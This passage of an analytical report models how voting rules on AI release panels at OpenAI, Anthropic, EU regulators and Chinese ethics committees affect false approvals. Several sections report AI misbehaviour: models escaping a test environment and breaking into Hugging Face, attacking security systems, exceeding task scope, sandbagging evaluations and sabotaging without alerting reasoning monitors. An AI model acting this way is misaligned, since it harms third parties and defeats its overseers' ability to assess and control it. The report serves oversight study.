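The board would probably catch dangerous releases more easily when the group had opposed them. Of every 100 dangerous systems, the CEO releases 28, 18 over the group's objection and 10 with its support. The board can read the group's objections to the 18, but whatever misled the group about the other 10 may also mislead the board. If the board reversed 90% of the releases the group opposed and none of those it supported, 12% of dangerous systems would remain in use.

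The 10.4% at the start of the chain is based on the chair accepting the majority view, which the appendix does not require. The table shows two alternatives with the same CEO and board. In the second row, the chair is one of the five members and settles any 3–2 split.

| How the group reaches its recommendation | Dangerous: group recommends release | Dangerous: CEO releases | Dangerous: still in use after the board | Safe: group recommends release |
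|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10.4% | 28.3% | 14.1% | 94.2% |
| Chair settles close votes | 17.4% | 33.9% | 17.0% | 88.1% |
| Chair decides alone | 25.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |

A chair who listens to the others before deciding may judge better than a single reviewer, so the last row is a pessimistic estimate. But if the chair decides alone, the group does not get the benefit of a majority vote, however many experts it has.

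The group also has to decide whether a system has reached a High or Critical level, and it needs to judge the safeguards only if the system has. A dangerous system can get through if the group makes a mistake on either question. If the group answered both by majority, with a p_D of 0.25 each time and independent errors, it would let 19.6% of dangerous systems through, the same rate as when a developer can take a blocked system to a second panel.

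### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee's powers have grown. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its members included the CEO, Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. By September 2024, Altman had left the committee and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. The Decoder reported that the committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns.

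The committee gained a stronger legal position in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee would belong to the nonprofit and that a contract would give it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security decisions. The committee can halt a release even if the system passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a company director. On safety and security matters, members must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests.

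Under the 2025 appendix, the CEO's decision stands unless the board reverses it. The memorandum instead describes an approval right, under which a release should not go ahead until the committee agrees. But it also describes a power to halt releases, which again suggests that a release proceeds unless the committee acts. OpenAI has not published the contract or a voting rule for the committee.

The difference matters if the committee is evenly divided. In September 2024 its members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Suppose a committee of four votes by majority and its members have the usual p_D of 0.25 and p_S of 0.8. If it takes a majority to approve a release, a 2–2 tie blocks it, and the committee approves 5% of dangerous systems and 82% of safe ones. If it takes a majority to halt a release, a tie lets it proceed, and the committee approves 26% of dangerous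 systems, about five times as many, and 97% of safe ones.

A fifth member removes the problem when everyone votes. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who once led that work at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a condition that this appears to satisfy: within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.

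Christiano will probably be reluctant to vote for release. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% within a year and 15% within three, and does not think the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable. But one cautious member's influence depends on the committee's voting rule, which nobody outside OpenAI knows.

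Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but notes that the public does not know which releases were involved or why. Two delays are not enough to calculate a reversal rate, which also requires knowing how many systems the committee reviewed and how many of those were dangerous. A delay also differs from a reversal, because the same system may come back later with better safeguards or unchanged.

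The campaigners' main worry is that the committee has too little information to use its powers well. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff. It is also unclear whether anyone told them about the incidents that led up to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into the platform's systems. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation weeks earlier, but advised that there was no need to stop it.

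That harm occurred during testing, before any release decision, so a committee that voted only on finished products would have had nothing to vote on. A release panel's false approval rate therefore leaves out part of the danger from a system that can cause harm during testing.

### The joint board with Microsoft

A review also has no effect on a system that nobody sends to the reviewers. OpenAI and its investor Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review their most capable models before release. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported a former OpenAI employee's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed running such tests without a prior review.

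Keach Hagey described another case in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025. Altman had told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for evidence and found that it had approved only one.

Microsoft decided to go ahead in the Indian case. It is unclear from Hagey's account who authorised the additions in the other case. The joint board's vote counts and the evidence it considered are not public for either case. The accounts come partly from people who had fallen out with OpenAI's leadership, although Microsoft's confirmation supports the account of the Indian case.

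If one in five of the releases in the earlier example never reached the board, the share of dangerous systems left in use would rise from 14% to 17%. The increase would be larger if people were more likely to skip the review when they expected the board to refuse.

### The Astra decisions

OpenAI made several decisions about its Astra models in August and September 2026, and it published much more about the evidence than about who decided.

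In August OpenAI slowed Astra's development because it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The evidence came from the company's own evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI would expand its testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company had told the White House it planned to delay the release. Axios attributes the decision to OpenAI as a whole and does not mention a vote.

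The phrase "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on whoever believes the model is below the threshold. In the mock-jury example, moving that burden from objectors to the developer cut false approvals by about two-thirds. However, OpenAI applied this standard to Astra's capabilities, and the group could apply a different one when judging whether its safeguards were good enough.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. On a newer set of 20 flaws, it also found and used two previously unknown ones outside the set. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

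In the same announcement, OpenAI explains why it nevertheless thought the safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. The older model tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

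Under the 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group judges the capability level and the safeguards. It presumably did so here, but the announcement uses "we" throughout and doesn't name the group or the person who made the final decision.

Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI departed from its own framework, which requires the company to halt further development of a Critical system until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before updating the framework. The campaigners call the new protections improvised. OpenAI could reply that it did pause, for two weeks in some cases and longer in others, and resumed only after setting new safety and security requirements. The disagreement is partly about whether a company can set a standard at the same time as it judges whether it has met that standard. A panel in that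 position has no fixed threshold to apply, so its members' p_D could rise without anyone noticing.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it was also harder to monitor. In tests where OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors that read its written reasoning.

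This finding affects the advisory group, the CEO and the committee, because all three depend on the company's evaluations. If a model could underperform on them without being told to and without being detected, the board would probably catch fewer mistakes than the 50% reversal rate implies. OpenAI did disclose the weakness publicly, so outside experts could assess it.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), the committee has the final say on new models, including Astra. If so, it approved this release or at least chose not to stop it. Neither that report nor OpenAI's overview records a vote, and Christiano had not yet joined.

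Later that month OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) attributes the decision to the agent's failure to stay within the scope of its tasks, the same kind of behaviour on which OpenAI had reported an improvement three weeks earlier. Again, the reports name only the company as the decision-maker and give no record of a vote. The advisory group may have objected and the CEO agreed, the committee may have refused, or the CEO may have acted before either needed to.

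Neither the cancellation nor the release of a Critical model is enough to show whether the chain works. Suppose that GPT-6.1 Astra was dangerous. A chain that lets through 14% of dangerous systems would have had an 86% chance of stopping it, and one that lets through 28% would have had a 72% chance. The cancellation therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the stricter chain by only 1.2. Telling the two chains apart with reasonable confidence would require their verdicts on about 50 systems known to be dangerous.

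### Executive responsibility or a binding veto

OpenAI says little about why the CEO should have the power to decide without the advisory group. The only explanation in the appendix is that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by refusing to finish its review. OpenAI also promises clear roles in the framework, and there is a reasonable case for giving the decision to one person. Everyone knows who is responsible if the decision goes wrong, whereas in a group that must agree, each member can assume that someone else would have objected. A CEO can also act faster than a divided group when new evidence shows that a released system is dangerous, and can consider how strong an objection is, which a vote count doesn't measure.

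The case for a binding veto starts from the CEO's incentive to override objections, since the CEO answers for the company's commercial success and a delay costs money and may help competitors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the nonprofit's right to approve safety decisions and halt releases. In its 2026 report, the campaign asks OpenAI to publish the contract behind that right and confirm that it would survive a stock market listing. The campaign also questions the directors' independence, because most of them sit on both boards and two who joined in July run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

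These arguments are partly compatible, since a CEO can be responsible for every release while a committee has the right to refuse. In the chain, if the committee simply refused every system the advisory group had objected to, it would cancel every override and cut false approvals from 28% to 10.4%. The committee would need access to the group's recommendation and the willingness to enforce it, but no technical expertise.

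Further improvement would require the committee to judge independently. If it had five members as good as the reviewers, voted by majority and made independent errors, it would approve only 10.4% of the dangerous systems that the CEO wanted to release. The chain would then release 2.9% of all dangerous systems and still release 90% of safe ones. At a κ of 10, its loss would be 0.39, slightly lower than the 0.42 for a single panel that needs four of five votes.

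The reviewers might become less careful if they knew a committee would check their work. If this raised their p_D from 0.25 to 0.35, the chain would release 4.0% of dangerous systems instead of 2.9%, so most of the benefit would remain. Shared evidence is a greater threat than carelessness if the committee sees only the company's summary, so the campaigners' complaint about staff matters as much as the legal wording of the veto.

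OpenAI could make its process easier to judge, without changing who decides, by publishing for each major release whether the advisory group recommended it, whether the CEO followed the recommendation, and how the committee voted. The framework already requires the company to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and it lets employees request a summary of the group's recommendations. Christiano says the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. For the Astra decisions, outsiders can examine some test results but cannot tell whether anyone at OpenAI voted against the release.

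## Written approval rules: two signatures, two-person checks and two-thirds votes

OpenAI has published who decides on a release but not how its reviewers vote. Some other companies and governments have written down how many people must agree, which makes it possible to estimate error rates from the rule. The estimates below use the same illustrative reviewers as before, with p_D = 0.25 and p_S = 0.8.

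### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic sets out its rules for dangerous systems in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework that it revises often. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Every three to six months, staff write a Risk Report on the company's public models and its riskiest internal ones. Two people, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (who is in charge of carrying out the policy), then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans for development and release can go ahead.

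The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, and the possible readings give very different results.

| If the two disagree | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| The system is blocked | 6.3% | 64% |
| The CEO decides | 25% | 80% |
| One approval is enough | 43.8% | 96% |

The first reading is the most natural, since the report goes to both of them for approval. But the CEO runs the company where the officer works. If an officer who would have objected defers to an approving CEO half the time, the false approval rate rises from 6.3% to 15.6%.

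Even with two independent signatures, the rule performs poorly for these reviewers. At a κ of 10, its loss is 0.99, compared with 0.42 for a four-of-five rule and 1 for blocking every system. The real approvers may well judge better than these reviewers, because they read a report that specialists have written and colleagues have criticised, but a mistake in the report could mislead both approvers.

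The same two people made the decisions under earlier versions. In version 2.2, from May 2025, they ruled on a Capability Report, which argued that a model was not close to a dangerous threshold, or on a Safeguards Report, which argued that Anthropic's protections were good enough. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to tell the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who appoint directors to the board. Now they tell both bodies promptly after approving a report. Neither body had a vote under the old rule, but advance notice gave them a chance to object.

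The rules on feedback, by contrast, have become stricter. Under version 2.2, the company usually collected comments to improve its future methods, and expected to ask for them before a decision only when the stakes were high. Now the CEO and the officer receive internal criticism along with the report. This is probably an improvement, because groups in the hidden-profile experiments often decided without hearing what one member knew. At least 200 employees also see each final report without redactions, but only after the decision has been made.

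The largest change is in what approvers must judge before they sign. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. Under version 2.2, the company also had to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it. Since version 3.0, in February 2026, approvers have instead judged whether a system's benefits justify its risks, and they may take competitors into account. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace.

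A competitor's expected release can change the error rates even if the number of required signatures stays the same. An approver who thinks a competitor will soon release something equally dangerous will see less harm in a false approval, which lowers κ, and will approve on weaker evidence. If that raised p_D, the chance that one approver accepts a dangerous system, from 0.25 to 0.4, two independent approvers would approve 16% of dangerous systems instead of 6.3%.

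When the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the policy also requires the board and the trust to approve the report. If each body counts as one more independent reviewer, requiring all four approvals lets through 0.4% of dangerous systems and 41% of safe ones. This estimate is optimistic, because all four would be relying on the same report and the CEO is also a director. It is also unclear who decides whether the comparison played a major role. If the CEO and the officer do, they can determine whether they need anyone else's approval.

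### Releases between reports and outside review

Anthropic can release a new model without a new Risk Report. If the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of the risks, but the policy does not require both signatures on it. The officer's general duties include approving deployment decisions. If the officer alone approved such a release, the false approval rate would be that of a single reviewer.

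Outside reviewers can criticise a report but not block it. Anthropic must commission a review only if the report covers a model that has passed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The threshold is roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The reviewers have about 30 days to comment publicly, and they may finish after the release. In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave the trust the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) reports that the trust had not requested a review of the August report and urges it to request one next time.

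In November, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but Anthropic's duty to commission an outside review depends on a particular model crossing the threshold. By its own account, the company could therefore pass the threshold without having a model that requires review.

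Google DeepMind and Microsoft also assigned release decisions to senior people in their 2025 frameworks: internal governance councils at Google DeepMind, and the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, at Microsoft. Neither framework gave the number of votes needed for approval, so readers can't tell how strict the process is. For three executives of the same quality as the reviewers, the false approval rate would be 1.6% if all had to agree, 15.6% under majority rule and 57.8% if any one could approve.

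### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the settings where a wrong match could do the most harm.

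The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this kind of system until December 2027 at the latest, so the requirement may not apply until then.

Article 14(5) governs what people do with a system's output. The Act uses a separate assessment to decide whether a company may sell the system. A false approval under Article 14(5) means confirming a wrong match, which can happen every time someone uses the system.

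Suppose a system flags 1,000 people, only 10 of them correctly, and a trained checker confirms 90% of correct matches and 5% of wrong ones. A single checker would confirm 9 correct matches and about 50 wrong ones. Two independent checkers who must agree would confirm about 8 correct matches and two or three wrong ones.

The second checker helps much less if the same faces mislead both. Suppose one wrong match in ten is a close lookalike, and each checker accepts half of these and rejects all other wrong matches. Each checker still confirms 5% of wrong matches, but both would now confirm about 25 wrong matches, ten times as many as in the independent case. The Act's requirement that they check "separately" should prevent one from copying the other, but it does not make lookalikes easier to spot. The checkers also need not be very independent of each other, since the Act's recitals allow both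 to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

### Two-thirds votes on China's ethics committees

China has a voting threshold for research and development. Under measures from 2023, organisations whose research raises ethical problems must set up a review committee. *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists topics that need review, including AI that could be used to sway public opinion and largely autonomous systems whose decisions could endanger lives. A committee must have at least seven members, at least five must attend, and two-thirds of those present must approve a decision.

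These committees often judge a project before there is a finished system to test, so a release panel's p_D and p_S are only a rough guide here. The same two-thirds rule is stricter at some meetings than at others, because attendance varies and the number of votes required must be a whole number.

| Members present | Approvals needed | Dangerous systems approved | Safe systems approved |
|---|---|---|---|
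| 5 | 4 | 1.6% | 73.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 3.8% | 90.1% |
| 7 | 5 | 1.3% | 85.2% |
| 8 | 6 | 0.4% | 79.7% |
| 9 | 6 | 1.0% | 91.4% |

Under a two-thirds rule, a committee of seven makes almost three times as many false approvals when one member is away. If four members favour a project and three oppose it, it fails, but if one of the objectors misses the meeting, it passes by four votes to two. A release panel could avoid this by requiring a fixed number of approvals, so that an absence never makes approval easier.

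The threshold applies to refusals as well as approvals, so this is what Goodin and List call a symmetrical special-majority rule. A seven-member committee that could only approve or refuse would fail to decide on 23% of dangerous systems and 14% of safe ones. But the committee can also approve a project with changes, or ask for changes and review it again, and either option may attract members who would otherwise deadlock. If the work can't start without approval, a deadlock has the same effect as a refusal, except that the developer can more easily argue for another attempt.

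### What a second review adds

For a list of high-risk activities, a group of experts from outside the committee must review the project again after the committee approves it. The list includes developing some kinds of AI, such as systems that can mobilise public opinion.

Suppose that five of seven committee members must approve a system, followed by four of five experts, and that all twelve judge independently. The false approval rate is then

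0.0129 × 0.0156 = 0.0002

or about one dangerous system in 5,000. The second review divides the rate by 64. It also lowers the share of safe systems approved from 85% to 63%, so it is worthwhile only when κ is above about 18. This is a good reason to reserve it for a short list of activities and not to apply it to everything.

The calculation changes if some systems are hard for everyone to judge. Suppose one dangerous system in ten has faults so hard to find that each reviewer has a 0.7 chance of approving it, while the chance for the other dangerous systems is 0.2. The average p_D is still 0.25, but the committee approves 6.9% of dangerous systems, and both the committee and the experts approve 3.4%. The second review prevents only about half of the false approvals, and the final rate is 170 times the rate for independent reviewers.

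New evidence would help more than having new people read the old file. If testing left each expert with a 0.25 chance of approving any dangerous system, including the hidden cases, only 0.1% of dangerous systems would pass both reviews. An organisation that adds a second panel should therefore give it the time and access to run its own tests.

### China's measures for AI

China's industry ministry and nine other departments adopted separate measures for AI ethics reviews on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, reports that the measures single out several kinds of development, including systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect their behaviour, mental state or health. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes China's approach, built up since 2023,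 as self-review by institutions, with additional expert review for high-risk cases.

Under an earlier draft, which may differ from the final version, developers could either set up a committee or outsource the review, as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* explains. Outsourcing could provide reviewers whose salaries do not depend on the developer, but a developer that can choose its reviewers may look for lenient ones.

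The draft also required reviewers to re-examine approved projects at least every 12 months, or every 6 months for projects that had needed the experts' approval, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*. Emergency reviews would normally take no more than 72 hours.

A follow-up review is much stricter when approval expires unless two-thirds of the committee vote to renew it than when approval stands unless two-thirds vote to end it. Suppose seven members judge a dangerous project afresh, each with a p_D of 0.25. The project continues 1.3% of the time if it needs five votes to continue, and 24% of the time if the committee needs five votes to stop it.

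### States as approvers

The same question about defaults arises in a proposal for international control of AI chips. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss chips with an extra processor that could prove how they had been used or enforce rules on their use. States would have to agree on the rules and on later updates. Approval could require consensus among a set of approvers, or only a supermajority.

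Consensus protects each state from rules that its rivals might impose to disable its chips. But because the states are voting on restrictions rather than releases, it also lets the most risk-tolerant state veto any new restriction, whereas unanimity on a release panel gives the veto to the most cautious member.

For example, five states might consider a restriction that is needed to prevent a disaster. Four would each support it 95% of the time and the fifth only 20% of the time. If their decisions are independent, the restriction passes 16% of the time under unanimity and 85% of the time if four votes are enough. But unanimity protects whatever is already in place, so once the restriction is in force, it is hard to remove because the most cautious state can refuse.

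Aarne and Petrie also consider updates that expire and a baseline set of rules to fall back on. These could change who benefits from a veto. If the baseline is permissive, a risk-tolerant state can refuse to renew a restriction and wait for it to lapse. A strict baseline gives that state a reason to compromise, because it needs the others' agreement to keep using its chips as it wishes.

They suggest a hardware version of the two-signature rule for countries that do not trust one another. Two blocs would each design and make a processor to the same specification, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Unlike Anthropic's policy, this design specifies what happens after a disagreement. It would protect countries outside both blocs only as long as the blocs did not collude. Human reviewers need to be independent in the same way.

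### Giving minorities a limited veto

A threshold counts mild and severe objections equally, and a full veto lets one person block any approval. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) propose an intermediate arrangement in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, which studies how a group should decide which options are acceptable when it can accept several or none. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones they could accept.

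They prove that threshold rules are the only ones that treat all voters alike, treat identical options alike, never penalise an option for gaining support, and judge each option without regard to the others. So any rule that protects a minority more than a threshold does must lack one of these properties. Their own proposals drop the last one by comparing the options with one another.

In the simplest of their minority rules, the disapproval veto core, a group of s voters out of n can block an option if none of them finds it acceptable and all of them prefer more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options to it. This fraction shrinks as the group grows, so a small group can block only the options its members like least.

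A release panel could apply this to a choice among release plans, ranging from full public access to no release. Suppose five members consider ten plans, and the objectors rank the plans in the same order. One objector can block only the worst plan. Two can block the worst three, and three can block the worst five, provided they find all of those plans unacceptable.

With only two options, to release or not, the rule gives a minority no power to block release. Members who object to release prefer exactly half of the options to it, so s/5 must be more than one half, which means blocking takes three of the five members. The rule protects a minority only if the organisation offers the panel several plans, and whoever draws up the list could weaken that protection by adding extreme plans for the minority to use its veto on.

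Dong and colleagues prefer a version they call the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many voters find that option acceptable. It protects minorities and requires at least half of voters to accept any option that passes. They derive it from a game in which voters have budgets to spend on blocking options, and changing the budgets and prices gives different versions of the rule.

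They also argue that a group should not accept an option that some members reject when a clearly better one is available, such as one everybody accepts. A release panel could use this principle without the rest of the theory. If all five members would accept a release to a few hundred vetted users, a 4–1 vote for full public release would need more justification than a four-of-five rule requires. A panel that votes only on the developer's preferred plan may never learn that such an alternative exists.

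In experiments on five datasets, including political elections and ethical evaluations of AI, rules that could break one of the principles in theory also broke it in practice. But these experiments tested whether a rule respects people's preferences, not whether it leads to correct judgements about a hidden danger. On a safety panel, an objection may rest on evidence as well as on a member's tolerance for risk. Under the disapproval veto core, a lone reviewer who could prove that a system was dangerous would have no more power to block it than one with a vague suspicion.
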